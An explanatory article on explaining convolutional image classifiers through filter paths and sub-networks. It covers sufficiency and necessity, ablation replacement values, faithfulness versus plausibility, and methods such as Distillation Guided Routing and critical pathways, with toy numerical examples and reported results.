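# Explaining convolutional image classifiers by paths and filters, and checking that the explanations are faithful

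## How a convolutional classifier decides, and what an explanation of it claims

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image, as a grid of numbers, and returns a label for it, such as "blackbird". It has anywhere from a handful to a few hundred layers, each of which multiplies, adds and thresholds the numbers from the layer before. The multipliers are set by training, in which an algorithm runs the network on a large collection of labelled images and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Such networks became the usual entries in image-recognition competitions during the 2010s. They remain common in fields such as medical imaging, where there are often too few labelled images to train transformer networks, which need more data.

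Every step of a convolutional classifier's arithmetic can be inspected, but a list of all the steps would tell a person almost nothing about why one photograph was classified as a blackbird. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the extreme case of the full chain of functions that a network applies to an image, which does explain the prediction but is useless to a human. An explanation therefore has to leave out most of the computation, and the first difficulties are deciding what to leave out and how to check that the remainder still describes the network.

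### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph enters the network as three stacked grids, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of learned weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, writes down the sum, and moves the filter one position along. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, describes this as a sliding inner product. For a single input grid $x$ and a filter $w$, the output at position $(u,v)$ is

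$$y_{u,v} = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} w_{m,n}\, x_{m+u-1,\;n+v-1}$$

A filter whose three rows are all (−1, 0, 1) detects one kind of vertical edge. Over a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), dark on the left and bright on the right, the weighted sum of the pixels is 3. Over a uniform patch it is 0, and over the mirror-image patch, bright on the left, it is −3. The grid of these sums, called the filter's feature map, shows where in the image the edge occurs. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect the edge anywhere in the image.

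A layer usually holds many filters, and each produces its own map. A filter in the next layer spans the whole stack of maps: if the stack is 64 deep, a three-by-three filter has 576 weights. (Researchers also call a filter a channel, and the number it outputs, at one position or averaged over the image, its activation.)

The network then applies a threshold to each sum. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces every negative number with zero, so the −3 above becomes 0. As a result, a large share of the activations for any given image are exactly zero. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) calls a neuron dead when its activation is zero for the image being explained, though the same neuron may be active for another image.

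Pooling then shrinks the maps. A small window slides over each map and keeps only the maximum or average of the values inside it. A two-by-two window that moves two positions at a time turns a 224-by-224 map into a 112-by-112 one. Repeated over many layers, these steps tend to produce a hierarchy. In Carloni's description of object recognition, filters near the input respond to edges and blobs, and later ones respond to textures, patches, and parts of objects.

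In many networks the last convolutional layer feeds a global average, which reduces each map to a single number and discards where in the image the pattern was. The final layer holds one weight per filter for every class. It multiplies, adds, and produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A toy classifier with four filters and two classes makes the last step concrete. The image is a photograph of a red-winged blackbird.

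| Filter | Activation | Weight for "blackbird" | Adds | Weight for "cowbird" | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red patch | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| eye | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| branch | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| blue tinge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Logit | | | 5.5 | | 2.2 |

The blackbird logit is higher by 3.3, and the softmax turns that gap into a probability of about 96%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to both logits would not change them.

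The toy example is easier to explain than a real network in two ways. First, its filters have names, whereas a real network's filters have only index numbers, and someone has to find out what each one responds to. Second, its final layer is a weighted sum, so we can read each filter's share of a logit from the table. Filters in earlier layers act through further thresholds, so how much each one adds to the result depends on what the other filters are doing.

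### Three questions about one decision

Someone who asks why the network classified the photograph as a blackbird may want to know which parts of the network led to that label. A path identifies those parts. Khakzar and colleagues define a pathway as a union of paths from input to output, which is a sub-network. A related method sorts each layer's activity into a limited number of states and reports the sequence of states, or route, that the image passed through.

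A path of numbered filters is not very informative until we know what each filter responds to in an image. To find out what filter 212 responds to, for example, researchers search a collection of images for the patches that activate it most, or generate an artificial image that activates it as much as possible. This gives the filter a meaning, or at least a label, but doesn't show whether the filter affected the decision being explained.

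Filter masks address a comparison. Each filter gets a gate, a number that multiplies its output, and the search is for the gates that separate one class from another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?", and the toy classifier shows that the two can have opposite answers. The eye adds 1.5 to the blackbird logit, so it belongs in an answer to "why blackbird?". But it adds 1.8 to the cowbird logit, so in the contest between the two birds it counts against blackbird. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives blackbird's lead over cowbird as

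$$\text{lead} = 1\cdot\text{red} - 0.1\cdot\text{eye} - 0.2\cdot\text{branch} - 1.5\cdot\text{blue}$$

and the red patch is the only filter that raises it.

"Path" can mean a route through the network's layers, but in the "path methods" described in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), it means a line between two inputs, typically from a black image to the photograph, along which the method adds up gradients. The best known of these methods is the paper's own integrated gradients, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses "path" in the same sense.

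### One image or a whole class

The toy classifier's weights are the same for every photograph, but its activations depend on the photograph. A female red-winged blackbird is streaky brown and lacks the male's red shoulder, so the red-patch filter might output zero on her photograph. In that case the filter would not explain the label on her picture, even though it would still be the network's main evidence for the class.

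Experiments that switch filters off show how much the level of the question matters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored how selective each filter is for a class. They took its average activation on the class that excites it most, $\mu_{max}$, and its average on all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

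which runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (active for one class only). One would expect the selective filters to be the important ones. They were not. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428, and in an ImageNet network removing selective filters did no more harm than removing the rest.

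That result concerns performance over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared removing single units with removing random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. The difference in overall performance was small, but most units contributed to a subset of the classes. The two findings are compatible because a filter can be vital to three classes out of a thousand and barely affect the average.

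An explanation of a class therefore needs a set of images and a rule for combining them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) identifies the concepts a model requires to classify a whole set of images correctly, though the model may not require all of those concepts for each image.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

To say that certain filters "are why" the network chose blackbird can mean that they were enough for the label, or that the label depended on them. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $S$ a set of filters. Pick a replacement value for every filter. Then:

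- $S$ is sufficient if $c$ still has the highest logit when the filters in $S$ keep their activations and all the others take their replacement values.
- $S$ is necessary if $c$ no longer has the highest logit when the filters in $S$ take their replacement values and all the others keep their activations.

In the toy classifier, with zero as the replacement, the red patch on its own is both sufficient and necessary. In a real network, a set of features often has only one of these properties, because networks contain duplicates. Suppose a fifth filter also responded to red, with the same activation and the same weights. Each red filter would then be sufficient but not necessary, though the pair together would be necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) explains more generally that a sufficient set fails to be necessary whenever the features outside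 it also carry important evidence.

That paper's definitions are more demanding than the two above because they consider the model's output as well as its label. They also average over a reference distribution of replacement values. A set of features is sufficient if fixing it keeps the average output within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original. It is necessary if averaging over replacements for it brings the output within $\epsilon$ of the baseline, which is the model's average output when no feature is fixed. A mask that turns a confident prediction of blackbird into a narrow prediction of cowbird changes the label, but by this standard it may not have removed everything that mattered.

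The word "necessary" is also used for both single features and sets of features. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) defines a single feature as necessary exactly when it is in every sufficient set, so neither of the duplicate red filters is necessary by that definition.

The set of all filters is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sufficient sets, but "small" can mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates these meanings with a toy circuit, where a circuit is a subgraph of a network proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. The toy circuit has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines its components with exclusive-or, under which two equal terms cancel. The whole circuit computes $x_2$. Three of its components are $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = x_1$ and $v_3 = x_1$. The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the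 right answer, and removing any one member breaks it, so a search that tests removals one at a time will stop there. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is correct alone. A stricter search would also test removing several components together, but it could still stop at the pair $v_2$ and $v_4 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, which gives the right answer only when both are kept and is twice the size of the smallest sufficient set, $\{v_1\}$.

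Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, then removing components one at a time ends in a circuit from which nothing more can be removed without losing faithfulness. They also prove a duality between faithful circuits and blocking sets, which are sets of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. The smallest set that shares at least one component with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit.

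A stricter definition of "enough" removes the need to choose a replacement value. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) requires the kept features to guarantee the label whatever values the other features take within their range. For each rival class, the test holds the kept features at their actual values, sets every other feature to the value that most reduces the predicted class's lead over that rival, and checks that the lead is still positive.

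To apply this to the blackbird, suppose each activation can lie anywhere from 0 to 4. If only the red patch is fixed at 4, the lead can fall to 4 − 0.4 − 0.8 − 6 = −3.2, and the classifier chooses cowbird. If the blue tinge is also fixed at 0, the lead can't fall below 2.8. The smallest guaranteed explanation is therefore the red patch together with the *absence* of a blue tinge. The blue-tinge filter already outputs zero for this image, so every account based on zeroing filters would leave it out.

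The guarantee requires a known upper limit on every activation, and ReLU outputs have none. Hoarau and colleagues suggest squashing the activations into a fixed range, which may be impractical, or estimating the limits from samples, which weakens the guarantee to a statistical one. The method also works only on a layer that feeds directly into a linear one, normally the last.

### What it means to remove a filter

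All the other definitions above depend on a replacement value. The later layers still need an input when a filter is removed, so the experimenter has to replace the filter's output with some number, usually across its whole map.

| The filter outputs | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|
| zero | Zero means "pattern absent", and the later layers treat it that way. |
| its mean over a dataset | The average is neutral, even if the filter rarely takes that value. |
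| its value on another image | The other image's content is a fair stand-in for no information. |
| its present value, held constant | Only the filter's response to *changes* in the image should go. |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that a replacement meant to delete information about the image can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The later layers may compute as though the image were a different one, or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. For example, if the blue-tinge filter averaged 1 over the dataset, replacing its value with the mean would give cowbird 1.5 points that nothing in the photograph supports.

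To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a small language model, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as a value from another input. Most of the damage that the usual methods attributed to the component's importance was therefore an effect of the replacement.

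The mean is apparently not always the safer choice for image networks. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping a unit to its mean did more damage than clamping it to zero, and used zero from then on. The likely reason is the ReLU. Khakzar and colleagues argue that in networks with this threshold, a positive activation marks a feature as present and zero marks it as missing, so later layers routinely receive zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states no reason to expect zero to be neutral in the language models it studies. Both views may be right, since they concern different networks.

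Even in convolutional networks, a result obtained with one replacement value may not hold with another. Hadad and colleagues found circuits of filters using zeros or means as replacements, and checked whether each circuit's logits stayed close to the full network's over a continuous range of replacement values. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros passed, as did 33.3% of those found with means. On a traffic sign dataset, the pass rates were 38.0% and 40.5%. A search that certified every step reached 100% with circuits of about the same size, but it took around 5,400 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search. The networks tested were small benchmark networks.

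A different operation is to freeze a filter at its current value, as Khakzar and colleagues do with every neuron outside a chosen path. Freezing leaves all activations and the output for that image unchanged, but the frozen neurons no longer respond to small changes in the image. The result is a simpler network in which the output's sensitivity to each pixel comes only through the path. Freezing therefore cannot show whether a filter was needed for the decision, because the label stays the same by construction.

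### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that most later work follows. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

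Suppose a caption under the photograph reads "blackbird, because of the red shoulder, the glossy black feathers and the pointed beak". A birdwatcher would find this convincing, but the toy classifier has no filter for feathers or beaks, so two of the three reasons played no part in its decision. Real explanation methods can mislead in the same way. Guided backpropagation works backward from a network's output to the pixels and draws crisp, attractive heat maps of the object. Khakzar and colleagues report that it draws the same maps after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so the unchanged maps cannot show what the trained weights computed and are closer to reconstructions of the image.

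An explanation can also be faithful when the model's reasons are poor. In the toy classifier, a branch counts slightly towards cowbird, and a faithful explanation reports this even though a branch is poor evidence of the species. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* warns against confusing whether an explanation describes how the model decided with whether the model's grounds for the label are good.

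Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They also think no test of faithfulness should involve human opinion, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

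It is less settled what counts as a match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also agree. A sufficient set of filters shows behavioural faithfulness for one image and one choice of replacement. The reduced network may still reach "blackbird" differently from the full one, and a mask can even activate neurons that were inactive on the original image.

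An explanation leaves things out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that trying to label a whole method "faithful" or "unfaithful" is the wrong goal. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead, so that a method may be faithful enough to use on one task but not another, or for one neighbourhood of similar images but not for the rest.

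## Finding a small sub-network that reproduces one decision

A short explanation of one label would ideally use the smallest sufficient set of filters, but trying every set is impractical. VGG-16, a convolutional network that many of the studies below use, has about 4,000 filters, which gives around $2^{4000}$ possible sets. A common solution is to replace each filter's on/off switch with a gate that can take any value from zero upwards. Small changes to a gate then produce small changes in the output, so gradient descent, the method that trains the network's weights, can search for good gate values.

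Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) based a procedure called Distillation Guided Routing on this idea in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. Distillation means training a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. Here the small network is the large one with the outputs of most of its filters reduced, and it only has to copy the large network's output for a single image.

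### One gate per filter

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the full network gives to class $i$, and $q_i(\Lambda)$ the probability it gives when a gate $\lambda_k$ multiplies the output map of each filter $k$. The procedure looks for the gates that minimise

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i(\Lambda) \;+\; \gamma \sum_k \lambda_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is smallest when they are equal. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each gate and drives many gates to exactly zero. Wang and colleagues set its weight $\gamma$ to 0.05. They rule out negative gates because these would flip the sign of a filter's output and give the later layers values unlike any they normally receive.

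For each image, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the unmodified network and record the probabilities.
2. Set every gate to 1, which leaves the network as it was.
3. Hold the network's weights fixed and take 30 gradient steps on the gates, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. After each step, clip the gates to the range from 0 to 10.
4. Keep the gates with the lowest loss among those that leave the top class unchanged. If no step qualifies, reset every gate to 1.

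The procedure doesn't use the correct label, so it works the same way for images that the network gets wrong. Thirty steps are barely enough to switch off a filter that has no influence on the output, because with these settings the penalty alone takes 29 steps to bring its gate from 1 to 0.

In the toy blackbird classifier, the full network scores blackbird 3.3 higher than cowbird. Closing the gates on the eye, branch and blue-tinge filters and setting the red-patch gate to 0.825 gives the same difference, so both probabilities match exactly. The penalty then lowers the red-patch gate to about 0.75. Below that, the loss from matching the full network less closely outweighs the reduction in the penalty. The eye filter drops out of the explanation because it favours cowbird.

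Gates can also rise above 1. Suppose two filters raise the lead by 3 and 1. With both gates at 1, the lead is 4 and the gates sum to 2. Closing the weaker filter's gate and raising the stronger one's to 1.33 keeps the lead at about 4 but lowers the sum to 1.33, which reduces the L1 penalty. Wang and colleagues deliberately allow this, to compensate for the change in the distribution of outputs when other filters are turned down.

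But the result is then not strictly part of the original network. The strong filter never had that output on this image, and its extra third compensates for a filter that the explanation leaves out. Gates between 0 and 1 also alter the network, by weakening filters. To claim that the surviving filters are a sufficient set as defined earlier, one would have to set their gates back to 1, keep the others at 0, and check the label again.

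### What the gates preserve

Wang and colleagues ran the procedure on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For comparison, they repeatedly removed the 2% of remaining weights or filters with the smallest weights or activations, stopping when the top class changed. In a supplement, they repeated the experiment on two other standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

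| Network | Method | Filters kept | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | full network | 100% | 90.0% |
| | smallest weights removed | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| | smallest activations removed | 88.8% | 84.9% |
| | learned gates | 13.5% | 88.5% |
| AlexNet | full network | 100% | 78.7% |
| | smallest weights removed | 93.2% | 73.7% |
| | smallest activations removed | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| | learned gates | 22.4% | 77.2% |
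| ResNet-50 | full network | 100% | 92.6% |
| | smallest activations removed | 72.3% | 87.3% |
| | learned gates | 12.0% | 89.1% |

Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class, is identical for all the methods on a given network because each is designed to keep the top class, so it is not evidence for any of them. Top-5 accuracy is more informative because nothing forces it to stay the same, and the learned gates lower it by only about 1.5 points on VGG-16.

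The gap between 13.5% and 89% is harder to interpret. The comparison methods stop at the first change of label, even if removing a few more filters would restore it, and they can't strengthen the filters that remain. Some of the learned gates' advantage therefore probably comes from rescaling filters, and isn't evidence that they found the right ones.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the network needs the filters with gates above zero, which they call critical nodes. For each image, they masked the 1% of critical nodes with the largest gates and left the rest of the network intact. This removed about five filters per image, or 0.13% of the total. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.8 points, from 70.8% to about 37%, and top-5 accuracy fell by 26.9 points. When they masked all the critical nodes, accuracy was close to zero.

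This test is better evidence than the table because it leaves the other filters at their normal strength. It shows that filters with large gates matter to the original network. A stricter test would also mask the same number of the most active filters, to see whether 30 steps of optimisation find any important filters that a simple ranking by activity would miss.

The gates also carry information about the image. Clustering the gate vectors within the ImageNet class for tench, a freshwater fish, separated side views of the fish from photographs of anglers holding one. Wang and colleagues also used the gates to detect adversarial images, which are altered almost invisibly to make the network mislabel them. In the early layers, the gates for such an image resembled those for the original photograph, but in later layers they came to resemble those for the attacker's target class.

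With one training image per class, a detector that used only the gates reached an AUC of 0.905 on VGG-16 and 0.753 on AlexNet. (AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random altered image above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) These results show that the gates vary systematically with the image, which is necessary for a useful detector. They are weaker evidence that the gates identify the filters responsible for the label, because a filter's ordinary activations also vary systematically with the image.

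### From one image to a class

Each gate vector is specific to one image. The simplest way to describe a class is to average the vectors of many images in that class, as *DRNet* (2019) does with 100 vectors per class. *DRNet* does this to save computation. A device that only needs to tell cats from dogs can run the filters that matter to either class and leave the rest off. The kept filters run at their normal strength, so the result is part of the original network.

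For VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, two-class tasks needed 33% of the filters on average. Accuracy fell from 99.00% to 98.85% for telling planes from trucks, and from 92.85% to 92.20% for telling cats from dogs, which needed 40% of the filters. A filter is kept if its average gate reaches 0.006 for at least one of the classes. This rule is generous, since a filter with a gate of 0.6 on one image and zero on the other 99 would pass. The class description is therefore close to a union of the filters used for any image.

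On ImageNet, the reduced networks were on average 14.29% more accurate on tasks with two classes. The higher accuracy is useful on a device, but it makes the reduced networks less faithful as explanations, because a sub-network that corrects the full network's mistakes is not reproducing its decisions.

Another option is to learn one set of gates for the whole class from the start. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, train each set on about 1,000 images of the class and an equal number from other classes, for five passes through the data. They convert the class's logit alone into a yes-or-no probability, and fit the gates to match the full network's probability using binary cross-entropy plus an L1 penalty. The method therefore preserves how strongly the network responds to, say, "blackbird", but the other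 999 logits are free to change, so a different class may come second.

Classes with similar meanings ended up with similar gates, which suggests that the sub-networks reflect something the network learned. Wang, Hu and Su also drew heat maps from the sub-networks and measured how well they located the object. Across six heat-map methods and three networks, the error fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions were on ResNet-50. One was Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights the last convolutional maps, whose error rose from 42.6% to 45.1%. However, locating the object tests plausibility more than faithfulness. If the full network relied partly on the background, a faithful map would show the background and score worse.

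*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018) ranks the filters by a formula instead of by learning. It multiplies each filter's average activation on the class by how sensitive the class's logit is to that filter. In the last six convolutional layers of a CIFAR-10 network, it keeps the top 10%, or about 52 of 512 filters per layer. It leaves the earlier layers intact because their filters detect colours and edges needed for every class. It also sets the biases (constants added to the logits) to zero, since the old ones no longer suit the smaller network.

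Without retraining, the sub-network for a class accepted 98.6% of that class's images and 11.0% of the others. Among 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, it would accept about 99 of the 100 images in its class and 99 of the 900 others, so about half of its acceptances would be wrong. The selected filters are nearly sufficient for recognising the class, but much less adequate for ruling out other classes.

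### Predicting the path with a second network

Optimising gates separately for every image is slow and can give quite different paths for two similar photographs. Several researchers have instead trained a module to predict the path. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues add a controlling module to each layer and train it to select filters so that the selection carries as much information as possible about the input image.

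Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, leave the network unchanged and train a separate generator, GEN-CNP, to produce a mask over individual neurons, meaning single positions in a filter's map. Small convolutional blocks first shrink the maps from every layer to a common size. A shared module then scores the patterns from all layers together, so class information from late layers can influence the choices in early ones. Finally, decoders expand the scores back to each layer's original size and round them to 0 or 1, so the mask can keep or remove a neuron but not amplify it.

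The training loss again combines cross-entropy with the full network's output and a penalty on the size of the mask. Because the generator is trained on the whole dataset, explaining a new image takes one pass through the generator. The number of neurons kept varies from image to image, which seems right because some photographs are harder to classify than others. Lin and colleagues found that forcing every image to the same sparsity lowered faithfulness on their measures.

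On ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, they compared GEN-CNP with Distillation Guided Routing at the same average sparsity. They measured how many percentage points of confidence the masked network lost, counting only images it still classified correctly:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-CNP | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Routing, gates started at 1 | 52.0 | 94.2 |
| Routing, gates started at random | 79.0 | 94.7 |

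On VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, routing kept the correct label on 99.95% of images but lost 94 points of confidence. With 1,000 classes, a label can rank first with a probability of only a few per cent, so agreement on the top class is a very weak test.

The comparison puts routing at a disadvantage, because routing normally determines the sparsity separately for each image. The accuracies are also odd. Lin and colleagues report 99.93% for the unmodified AlexNet, while Wang and colleagues measured 55.8% on full-size ImageNet images. Lin and colleagues mark their accuracy column as for reference only. The ranking of the methods may well hold, but the absolute numbers are difficult to rely on.

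GEN-CNP's paths for images of the same class are also much more alike. On ImageNet, two such images shared about 58% to 60% of the neurons in their combined paths, compared with 19% to 27% for routing started at 1. Lin and colleagues then built a path for each class from the neurons that appeared in the paths of most images in a sample from that class. These class paths worked on other images of the class, even when the sample was small.

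They regard this consistency as a sign that the paths contain the neurons relevant to the class. It could also come from the generator. In AlexNet's first layer on CIFAR-10, the generator's scores varied 87.5% less within a class than the layer's own features did. First-layer filters respond to edges and colours, which differ a lot between photographs of the same kind of animal. A selection that hardly varies there may reflect what the generator learned about the class more than what the network did with the photograph. Lin and colleagues accept that making paths entirely specific to a class would reduce their faithfulness, and aim for a balance. (A mask can even carry the answer by itself, a problem for the later section on masks that separate two classes.)

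### The right output from neurons that were dead

All the learned methods above search for a small set of gates that preserves the output. Khakzar and colleagues call this the pruning objective. For an image $x$, neurons with activations $a$, and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, it is

$$\min_{m}\; L\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le \kappa$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's response, $L$ measures the difference between two responses, $m \odot a$ multiplies each activation by its mask value, and $\kappa$ is the number of neurons the path may contain. Their objection is that a sub-network can satisfy this objective by using neurons that did nothing in the original run.

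A network with two inputs is enough to show how. Let $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and let

$$h_1 = \text{relu}(a - b), \qquad h_2 = \text{relu}(b - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

| | $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ masked | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $a$ masked | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the original run, $h_1$ is zero and the whole output comes from $b$ through $h_2$. Masking $b$ removes what was holding $h_1$ at zero, so $h_1$ becomes active, and $h_2$ drops to zero. The output is still 2, but it now comes through $h_1$ instead of $h_2$.

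Both $\{a, h_1\}$ and $\{b, h_2\}$ therefore reproduce the output exactly with two of the four parts, so the pruning objective scores them equally. But the path through $a$ is a false explanation of the original run, because a small change to $a$ in that run would not have changed the output.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately keeps dead neurons, to find out how far this can go in a real network. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which estimates the effect of removing the neuron. Ordinary greedy pruning would remove the neurons with the lowest scores, starting with the dead ones, which score zero. This algorithm instead removes the live neuron with the lowest score, recalculates the scores and repeats. As live neurons are removed, some dead ones become active and end up in the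 path.

They ran this and several other methods on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons that the perverse algorithm kept had been dead on the original image, compared with about 8% for Distillation Guided Routing with all gates started at 1.

The 69% figure shows that a path can score well on the pruning objective and still be mostly irrelevant. It comes from an algorithm designed to fail, so it does not estimate how often ordinary methods go wrong. The 8% figure applies to a method people would use, and it is fairly reassuring. It may not carry over exactly to the original procedure, because Khakzar and colleagues describe one gate per neuron, whereas Wang and colleagues use one per filter, and a filter is dead only if its map is zero everywhere.

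An inactive neuron can still matter if its inactivity helps the prediction, as the absence of a blue tinge did in the toy classifier. This does not justify a sub-network whose output comes from a neuron that was inactive in the original run.

### Why the starting point matters

When Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values between 0 and 1, the paths drifted much further from the neurons that were originally active. The two-input example suggests why, if we put gates on $a$ and $b$ and leave $h_1$ and $h_2$ open.

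If both gates start at 1, the network begins in its original state. $h_1$ is dead, so changing the gate on $a$ doesn't affect the output. Only the penalty acts on that gate, and it closes the gate. The penalty also lowers the gate on $b$, but the output then falls below 2 and the matching term counteracts the penalty. The search ends at $\{b, h_2\}$, the path the network used.

Now suppose the gates start at 0.9 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$. The gated inputs are 1.8 and 0.9, so $h_1$ is 0.9 and $h_2$ is 0. The output is 0.9, which is too low, and the quickest way to raise it is to open the gate on $a$ further and close the one on $b$. The search therefore ends at $\{a, h_1\}$. A quarter of random starting points are in this region, where only the wrong neuron is active.

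The path therefore stays faithful in large part because the gates start at 1, and nothing in the objective keeps it faithful. Wang and colleagues chose that starting point without discussing its role. According to Khakzar and colleagues, it explains why the original paths looked meaningful. Lin and colleagues' data partly support this explanation. On VGG-11 with ImageNet images, paths within a class overlapped by 27.4% when the gates started at 1 and by 7.3% when they started at random values, but on AlexNet the two overlaps were almost the same.

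Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximized the network's response while it was restricted to a given path. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of neurons excluded, the paths from the pruning objective produced something resembling noise, except for the path from routing started at 1. On a bird photograph, the top neuron that routing started at 1 found in the last convolutional layer responded to feathers, while the top neurons of the other pruning methods had no visible connection to the bird. These are a few pictures judged by eye, so they illustrate the numerical results more than they strengthen them.

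Khakzar and colleagues add, on the poster for their paper, that different pruning methods choose paths that do not overlap, and conclude that many paths satisfy the objective. They instead select neurons by how much each contributes to the output in the original run, which excludes dead neurons from the start.

### Matching more than the output

Another remedy still searches for a small explanation but also requires it to match the network's intermediate activations. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) does this with a mask over pixels. For each image, it trains a small network to choose which pixels to keep. The loss compares the activations in several layers for the masked and original images, and includes other terms that preserve the label and make the mask small and compact. In the example with two inputs, masking $b$ leaves the output unchanged but moves $h_1$ from 0 to 2 and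 $h_2$ from 2 to 0, so a squared-error comparison of the hidden layer would give 8 instead of 0.

The match is still only approximate. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the network's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. Suhail and colleagues then pass the masked image through the network, keep the most active filters in each layer, and draw connections between them. They score a connection by the absolute size of its weights times the activity of the filter it comes from. The score ignores the sign of the weights, so a connection that strongly suppresses the next filter can score as high as one that strongly excites it. The graph shows where activity is high, but those filters would still have to be run alone to find out whether they are enough to reproduce the decision.

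Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, find sub-networks that preserve the activations of one chosen feature inside the network, rather than the network's decision, either over many images or for particular ones. Because there are fewer layers between the image and the target, the search has less freedom to redistribute the computation. The method can also split a feature that responds to several unrelated things, by finding a separate sub-network for each kind of image that activates it.

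We can also test directly whether work has moved between components by comparing how much the output changes when the same component is removed from the full network and from the sub-network. In the example, removing $h_1$ from the original does not change the output, while removing it from the path $\{a, h_1\}$ takes the output from 2 to 0. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies this test to connections in transformer language models. On four tasks, with over 96% of the connections removed, the two changes rose together almost linearly, and every connection that was important to the model was also important to the sub-network. The paper still advises checking any insight from a sub-network on the full model.

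A sub-network can also match the full network on one image only because of that image's exact values. If $b$ rises from 3 to 3.1, the original output becomes 2.1, but the path through $a$ still gives 2. Hadad and colleagues, who varied the replacement values in the earlier test, also varied the image. They joined each sub-network to the full network at a shared input and used a verification program to check whether the logits stayed close throughout a small neighbourhood of the images.

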